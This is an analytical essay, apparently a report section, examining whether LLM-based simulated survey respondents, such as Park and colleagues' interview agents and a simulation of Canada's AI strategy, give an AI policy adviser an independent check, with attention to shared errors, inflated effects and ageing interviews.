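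Park and colleagues' AI interviewer is a subtler link between the agents' errors and the adviser's, because a language model chose the follow-up questions. Suppose a woman mentions that she drives her father to hospital. If the model treats this as a detail about her health care, it may ask about the hospital, and the interview may never record that no bus goes there. The interview then gives her agent no grounds for rejecting a road charge, and the base model supplies its default answer. An adviser that overlooks the same obstacle would seem to have public support.

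This effect is probably modest in the Stanford study, because the sociologists' script fixed the topics. But the pilot that compared AI and human interviewers was small and tested accuracy rather than the direction of the errors. The risk would be lower if the interviewer ran on a model unrelated to the adviser's, or if people who know the policy area wrote a fixed list of follow-up questions.

The wording of the question can also introduce an error. If the adviser describes its own proposal and says that a road charge will pay for better buses, the agents will respond to a promise that residents may not believe. Someone else should write the description and include the costs.

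Real people increasingly consult language models, so even human answers may not stay independent of the models on questions of fact. Spiro tested this with 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but no more than one would expect from people moving towards the truth. The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, so it provides little reassurance about the general public. The concern is weaker for opinions, because if an AI adviser persuades people to support a road charge, their support is real and a survey should count it.

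### The experiment that would answer the question

Neither Park and colleagues nor the three studies of overlapping errors report a correlation between the errors of anchored agents and those of a separate model. Researchers could easily measure it using an adviser from one developer and agents built on another developer's model. They would ask the adviser what percentage of a group of people will support each of, say, 150 proposals. They would then put the same proposals to no-information, demographic and anchored agents, and finally to the people themselves.

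For each type of agent, the researchers would subtract the human percentage from the simulated one and compare the result with the adviser's error on the same question. They should report the average error, the covariance and the correlation, since each leaves out information that the others provide. They should also estimate, for each kind of question, how much of the no-information error remains in the anchored agents' answers. The calculation at the start of this section assumed that the rest of the anchored agents' error is unrelated to the adviser's, and the researchers should test that assumption. If the agents fall back on a narrower stereotype that the adviser shares, the shared error is larger than the formula implies.

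Anchoring would have removed the shared error if the anchored agents' errors had no constant bias in common with the adviser's and their covariance with the adviser's errors was near zero. If the covariance fell but the correlation stayed near its original level, anchoring would only have made the shared error smaller. With 150 questions, a measured correlation of 0.8 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.73 to 0.85, and one of 0.57 roughly 0.45 to 0.67, so researchers could tell them apart. With 20 questions, the intervals would overlap widely. Many of the 150 questions would be related, which would widen the intervals somewhat.

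Some precautions would keep the correlation from being too high for uninteresting reasons:

- Both errors are measured against the same human answers, so chance variation in the sample affects both. Researchers can avoid this by scoring the adviser against a random half of the people and the agents against the other half.
- Some results surprise everyone, as in the forecasting study. A simple prediction that uses no language model, such as 50 per cent support for everything, would show how much correlation arises from the questions alone.
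- Repeating the test with the two models' roles swapped, and again with one model in both roles, would show how much a different base model helps.

The questions should also be new. Published results from the 2022 General Social Survey were closer to the Stanford participants' answers than any of the simulated populations were. An adviser that had learned those results in training would make few errors on that survey, but the test would be little evidence of how it would do on proposals that no one has polled the public about.

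A first version could still use existing data. Park and colleagues let academics apply for every agent's answers to the survey, along with the participants' own. A researcher would only need to ask another developer's model to predict the 150 totals and compare its errors with those of the demographic and combined agents. Asking the anchored agents new questions would require the Stanford team's cooperation, because the transcripts are private, but computing costs would not be an obstacle. At list prices, having a combined agent answer about 240 questions cost $1.91 per participant, or about $2,000 for all 1,052.

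## Whether accuracy on surveys carries over to policies nobody has lived under

A policy adviser has to predict a proposal's effects as well as public support for it. A city considering a road charge, for example, needs to know how many people would stop driving because of it. Suppose 70 per cent of commuters drive now and 60 per cent would drive with the charge, so the true effect is a drop of 10 percentage points. Agents that predict 80 per cent without the charge and 70 per cent with it are wrong about both shares but right about the effect. If they instead predict 70 and 50 per cent, they match present behaviour exactly but predict twice the true effect.

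A survey of today's commuters can check only what agents predict without a charge for driving into the city, so agents can score well on present attitudes and habits and still be badly wrong about the effect of the charge. Personal data may also help less here, because a driver who has never paid to enter the city can't describe the experience to an interviewer. If no similar city has tried the measure, the training corpus will contain little relevant evidence either. The economist Robert Lucas raised a related objection to economic forecasting models in 1976. The models relied on patterns in past behaviour, but people may change their behaviour when a government changes the rules.

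### Five games for real money

Researchers can get closer to behaviour by giving people choices with money at stake. Participants in the study by Park and colleagues could earn a bonus of up to ten dollars, depending on how they played five economic games. They divided money with a stranger (the dictator game), played both roles in the trust game (sending money to a partner and, as the partner, returning some), paid into a common pot (the public goods game) and chose whether to cooperate (the prisoner's dilemma). In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by refusing to cooperate, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both refuse.

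The interviews contained or implied only 5.5 per cent of these choices. The table shows the average error of each kind of prediction on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Source of the prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random guesses | 0.39 |
| The sample's average, for everyone | 0.28 |
| Demographic agents | 0.27 |
| Persona agents | 0.27 |
| Interview agents | 0.28 |
| Survey agents | 0.29 |
| Combined agents | 0.29 |
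| Fine-tuned model, demographics only | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuned model, interviews and survey answers | 0.24 |
| The person's own retest | 0.21 |

The differences among the five types of agent are small enough to be due to chance. When a player divides five dollars, an error of 0.28 means the prediction is off by $1.40. Anyone who knew the sample's average could have predicted as accurately without a language model.

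The fine-tuned models, which had learned from other participants' choices, did somewhat better. But Park and colleagues found that these models predicted the same answer for nearly everyone, a fault called mode collapse. This fault can lower the average error. Suppose three of five players send all their money, one sends half and one sends none. Predicting the average, 70 per cent, for each player gives an average error of 0.36. Predicting that everyone sends everything gives an error of only 0.30, although it overstates the total by 30 percentage points. A model can therefore predict individuals more accurately than the sample average does and still give a government the wrong total.

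Park and colleagues attribute the prompted agents' poor results to hyper-rationality, a tendency to choose whatever earns the player most. Someone who cared only about earnings would keep everything in the dictator game, send and return nothing in the trust game, contribute nothing to the pot and refuse to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. On their measure of this distortion, people score 0.013, demographic agents 0.042 and combined agents 0.043, so the personal data made no measurable difference. Agents did send and contribute less than people, but hyper-rationality doesn't fit the prisoner's dilemma results, where nearly all demographic agents cooperated and about a third of people refused. After fine-tuning, agents stopped playing selfishly and contributed too much instead.

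Agents may even err in opposite directions on attitudes and behaviour. The agents in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, which ran on a different base model, were more willing than people to say they would pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. If simulated people sound more generous than real ones but act less generously, a correction based on survey answers would make a forecast of behaviour less accurate.

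Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal what people value without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake. Earlier research found that when people can improve their reputation, fairly self-interested people increase their generosity more than generous people do. Two people who describe themselves very differently might therefore give similar amounts when their neighbours are watching. Park and colleagues propose adding questions about how a person would divide hypothetical sums, or a record of what the person does, such as their everyday computer use, neither of which was part of this study.

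### Five experiments and their inflated effects

The games have fixed rules. In an experiment, researchers change something for one group and measure the difference, which is closer to what a policy does. Park and colleagues took five experiments from a large project that had repeated published online studies. They chose ones that a language model could follow from text or images and whose effects 1,000 people or fewer would be enough to detect. The experiments tested

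- whether people judge a harm to be worse when someone causes it on purpose,
- how unfair treatment affects people's emotions,
- how people see the benefits of stepping into someone else's conflict,
- whether people are readier to harm someone whom others have dehumanised, and
- whether having power makes people less trusting.

Demographic agents overstated the effects by a median factor of 8.2. The factor was 5.8 for persona agents, 5.5 for survey agents, 5.2 for interview agents and 4.9 for combined agents.

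Part of this inflation arises because researchers measure an effect by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the spread of individual answers. Suppose a message raises the average answer by 0.2 points among both people and agents, but the spread is 1 point for people and 0.4 for agents. The measured effect is then 0.2 for people and 0.5 for agents. Combined agents exaggerated less partly because they reproduced the spread better. A city that wants to know how many cars will leave its roads needs the difference in averages, which agents with too narrow a spread may overstate by less than these factors suggest.

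The simulated effects correlated with the human ones at 0.92 for combined agents and at 0.91 to 0.94 for persona, survey and interview agents. These correlations would stay the same if every simulated effect were five times as large. Suppose agents predict that three measures will reduce car trips by 20, 10 and 5 per cent, when the true figures are 4, 2 and 1. The agents have correctly identified the best measure, but one option will always rank first, even when none of them works. If the best measure is worth its cost only when it cuts trips by at least 10 per cent, the city will waste money on it. Dividing every prediction by five would fix this only if the agents exaggerated every effect equally, which the city could not know without trials on people.

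There were also only five studies, so the correlation of 0.92 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.20 to 0.99. And the personal data seem to have contributed little to the ranking. Persona agents ranked the effects as well as combined agents did, even though they were no better than demographic agents at predicting individuals' survey answers. The base model's general knowledge was probably enough to rank the effects, and an adviser would have much of the same knowledge.

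The experiment on dehumanisation gives the best evidence for interviews. The original study, by Rai and colleagues in 2017, reported that dehumanising people makes others more willing to harm them for gain. Among the Stanford participants, the effect was only 0.04 and could easily have been chance. Agents with interviews also showed no significant effect, but agents without them did: 0.23 for demographic agents, 0.16 for persona agents and −0.16 for survey agents.

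If an adviser had relied on the published finding, demographic agents would have confirmed its mistake and interview agents would not have. Agents are useful as a check only if they disagree with the adviser when it is wrong. But agents can also miss a real effect. Many policies have only small effects, and Park and colleagues say their design has not yet properly tested those.

### Familiar designs and new ones

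People tend to keep the option already set for them, which researchers call the default effect. Governments use it when they enrol workers in a pension scheme and let them opt out. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, agents showed a default effect in a classic published design but not in a new one.

A likely explanation is that the base model was trained on the classic experiment and on textbooks and articles that repeat its result, so it can match the set-up to the published answer without simulating anyone's reluctance to change an option. A new design has no published answer to match, so the agents may weigh the options on their merits, which would fit their hyper-rationality in the games. A single comparison can't establish this, because the two designs may have differed in other ways.

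An adviser trained on similar text would have learned from the same experiments. It might recommend making a green electricity tariff the default because people keep defaults in published studies, and the simulated residents might keep the tariff for the same reason. If real residents would opt out because the tariff costs more, neither system would predict it. Testing the agents on famous experiments would make them look more reliable than they are, since the training text covers those results best.

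Most large tests of simulated experiments have this weakness, including *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024), the replication of 156 published studies that Hullman and colleagues cite. Its three models reproduced most of the main effects but only 46 to 63 per cent of the interactions. The simulated effects were typically two to three times as large as the human ones, and the models did worse on socially sensitive topics. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a project closer to policy. GPT-4 predicted the outcomes of 319 field experiments and was correct about 78 per cent of the time, but it did worse on studies of gender and those outside the West. Those field experiments were also published, so recall may account for some of the correct predictions.

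Users also cannot rely on intuition to tell which uses are safe. When Peng and colleagues asked experts to predict how well the agents in their mega-study would perform, the experts generally failed.

### Predicting experiments that no one had published

The best evidence that language models can do more than recall results comes from a study in Nature, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 preregistered survey experiments, which measured 469 effects in nationally representative American samples totaling 119,330 participants. One of the researchers, Robb Willer, also worked on the Stanford interview study.

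According to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, an article in the German newspaper taz, the researchers gave GPT-4 the design of each experiment and profiles of invented participants. Each profile listed age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and ideology, so these were demographic agents, built without interviews or survey histories. GPT-4 simulated each participant's answers, and the researchers compared the average answers between conditions to predict the experiment's effect.

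The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different set of 476 effects.

To rule out recall, the researchers looked separately at studies that had not been published or posted publicly by the time GPT-4's training data ended. The correlation for these remained high in the Nature study and was 0.90 in the working paper. GPT-4 can't have copied those results, but it may have learned from many similar experiments, because a new test of a political message often resembles older ones. That knowledge is useful, but an AI adviser could have it too.

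GPT-4 also overstated the effects, by a factor of about two. The overstatement was much larger in the five Stanford experiments, perhaps because five experiments are too few to give a stable figure, or because the studies used different models and measures. Taz reports that human forecasters overstate effects as well. An adviser, a simulated population and a panel of experts could therefore agree on a measure's effect and all overstate it.

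Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. The two therefore can't always have made the same errors. For someone checking an AI adviser, a panel of human forecasters may be a cheaper source of independent judgement than a thousand interviews, although no one has compared the two.

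The study's main limitation as evidence about policy is that survey experiments mostly measure what people say after reading something. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, which compare many interventions at once, with 606 effects in total. The correlations were lower than for the survey experiments, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Taz describes these as large studies with field experiments and says the predictions were much less accurate. Both the model and the experts seem to become less accurate as the outcome moves from what people say to what they do.

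Average effects can also hide what happens to particular groups. A road charge might barely change the average commute but put night-shift workers out of work. *LLMs as behavioral study participants* (2025) notes that most successful replications concern average effects in representative American samples, and that results may be more distorted when researchers study particular groups or differences between people. Ashokkumar and colleagues found broadly similar accuracy across demographic groups, but Bickley notes some differences that favoured white and Republican samples.

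Jacy Anthis, who supports simulation and expects another year of work to improve it substantially, says in Stanford HAI's *Social science moves in silico* that models do not generalise well to new settings. Josef Brüderl, a sociologist in Munich, warned the German Science Media Center that if simulation becomes common, findings from simulated data would feed into the next round of simulated data. An adviser trained on those findings would learn the simulations' errors as established results.

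### A simulated verdict on Canada's AI strategy

Researchers have used agents to judge a real policy that had not yet taken effect. In June 2026, the Canadian government released a national AI strategy, *AI for All*, which promises free AI training for everyone and aims to have 60 per cent of businesses using AI by 2034. The more than 11,000 Canadians who took part in its consultation were volunteers, and people with few digital skills may have been the least likely to respond. *Conditional Endorsement* (Das, Leduc and Guha, 2026) therefore simulated how adults with different skills would rate 20 of the strategy's policies.

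The study used 3,200 agents built from the Canadian part of the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies, a survey in which adults take tests of reading, arithmetic and problem solving. Each agent's prompt described selected characteristics of one respondent, including education, job, language, health, personality, trust in others and use of digital technology. The base model was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. No one interviewed the respondents for the project, and the survey does not ask about AI. The agents had more personal data than demographic agents usually do, but none of it stated the respondent's views on AI.

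The agents rated each policy from 1 to 6 on whether they supported it, whether it would improve adults' understanding of AI, and whether it would benefit their own personas. The table shows the percentage of ratings that were 4 or higher.

| Digital technology use at home | Personal benefit | Improves understanding of AI | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents | 56.4% | 35.9% | 99.5% |
| Above typical | 63.4% | 39.1% | 99.8% |
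| Typical | 57.7% | 37.5% | 99.7% |
| Below typical | 47.0% | 31.0% | 99.4% |
| No device ever used | 12.3% | 13.2% | 90.4% |

Das and colleagues call the pattern conditional endorsement, meaning agents approve of a policy's aim but doubt that it will reach them. The exception was free introductory AI training, from which agents with lower digital use were more likely to expect a benefit than those with higher use. The researchers recommend designing AI training first for adults with the fewest digital skills, with help in person, by telephone and on paper.

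That is sensible advice, but the simulation provides little independent evidence for it. The prompts stated how much each person used digital technology, and any language model would predict that someone who has never used a device would gain little from an AI programme. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the differences may partly reflect the model's assumptions about such labels. Their prompts also gave each agent a random selection of obstacles from the strategy, such as unequal access and threats to privacy, and asked for improvements in light of them, so some of the concerns the agents raised were already in their prompts. An AI adviser given the same strategy document could have written a similar list.

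The near-unanimous support is another warning sign. Pew's agents also agreed with one another on questions that divided real people. Das and colleagues cite news coverage of Canadians who were unhappy with the strategy, though such coverage doesn't measure how common their views were. Only nine of the 20 policies produced enough disagreement for the researchers to pair agents with opposing ratings. In the 1,533 conversations between these pairs, the second speaker opened by explicitly agreeing with the first 91.6 per cent of the time.

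The conversations did produce some specific ideas. In one, the agents worked out that a payment for attending training might reduce a person's social assistance, and they proposed a written assessment of eligibility beforehand. Officials could look into that possible reduction without trusting the simulation's percentages.

Das and colleagues did not compare the ratings with people's answers, which they leave to future work, and they say the ratings are not estimates of public opinion. The only findings about real Canadians come from an appendix, which compares survey respondents' test scores with how well they thought they had done. Men with a degree were the most likely to overestimate their scores (14.6 per cent), and women aged 55 and over with little schooling were the least likely (5.3 per cent). The researchers infer that confident, educated adults may need training in checking AI's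 output, a less obvious recommendation than the ones they drew from the agents.

### Interviews that age

The Canadian agents used survey answers from 2022 and 2023 to judge a strategy from 2026. In between, many people tried an AI chatbot for the first time. Someone the survey recorded as a light user of technology may since have started relying on a chatbot at work, or lost a job to one.

The Stanford interviews are also ageing, since participants gave them between May and July 2024 and finished the retest by early August. An agent asked about a new policy today combines a person's life as it was that summer with a base model trained on much later text. If a woman opposed road charges in 2024 because she drove her father to hospital, her agent will still answer that she opposes them after he has died or a new bus route has opened.

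The published scores don't measure this kind of error, because participants answered the survey right after the interview and again two weeks later. Park and colleagues compared that retest with General Social Survey panels, which question the same people two years apart. For 108 of 131 shared questions, participants' two-week consistency was higher than the panels' reliability estimate, which the researchers expected because views have more time to change over two years. An agent could therefore reproduce someone's 2024 answers perfectly and still be wrong about many of their present ones.

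When people's lives change after their agents are built, the resulting errors may partly cancel out once the agents' answers are added together. But events that push many people the same way, such as a recession or a scandal, make the agents wrong in the same direction. For example, Pew's agents, built from answers given in 2025, missed the fall in President Trump's approval in early 2026.

Whether the adviser shares such an error depends on how recent its information is. If it runs on a newer model or can search the news, it may correctly predict a change that the agents miss, and someone comparing the two might blame the adviser for a disagreement caused by old interviews. If the training data for the adviser and the agents' base model ends before the event, their predictions will agree but reflect public opinion from before it.

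Recent news could be added to the agents' prompt, but the base model would still have to predict how each person reacted to it. Interviewing people again would provide evidence of their reactions. Participants received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys, so repeating both with all 1,052 would cost about $63,000 in payments alone. Some would also drop out. Of the people the recruitment firm counted as finishing the first round, only 72 per cent completed the second, two weeks later.

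A cheaper approach would be to re-interview a random 200 participants each year and ask them new questions. Researchers could then build two agents for each person, one from the old interview and one from the new, and see how much accuracy the older agent had lost and on which subjects. Gallup plans to measure this loss for its own agents.

Even a recent interview describes someone who has not yet lived under the policy. In the first months of a road charge, a driver may pay it and complain. A year later she may have sold her car, and after three years she may have moved closer to work. To test forecasts of these later changes, researchers would have to build agents before a city introduced a charge, then follow people there and compare their behaviour with the agents' predictions.
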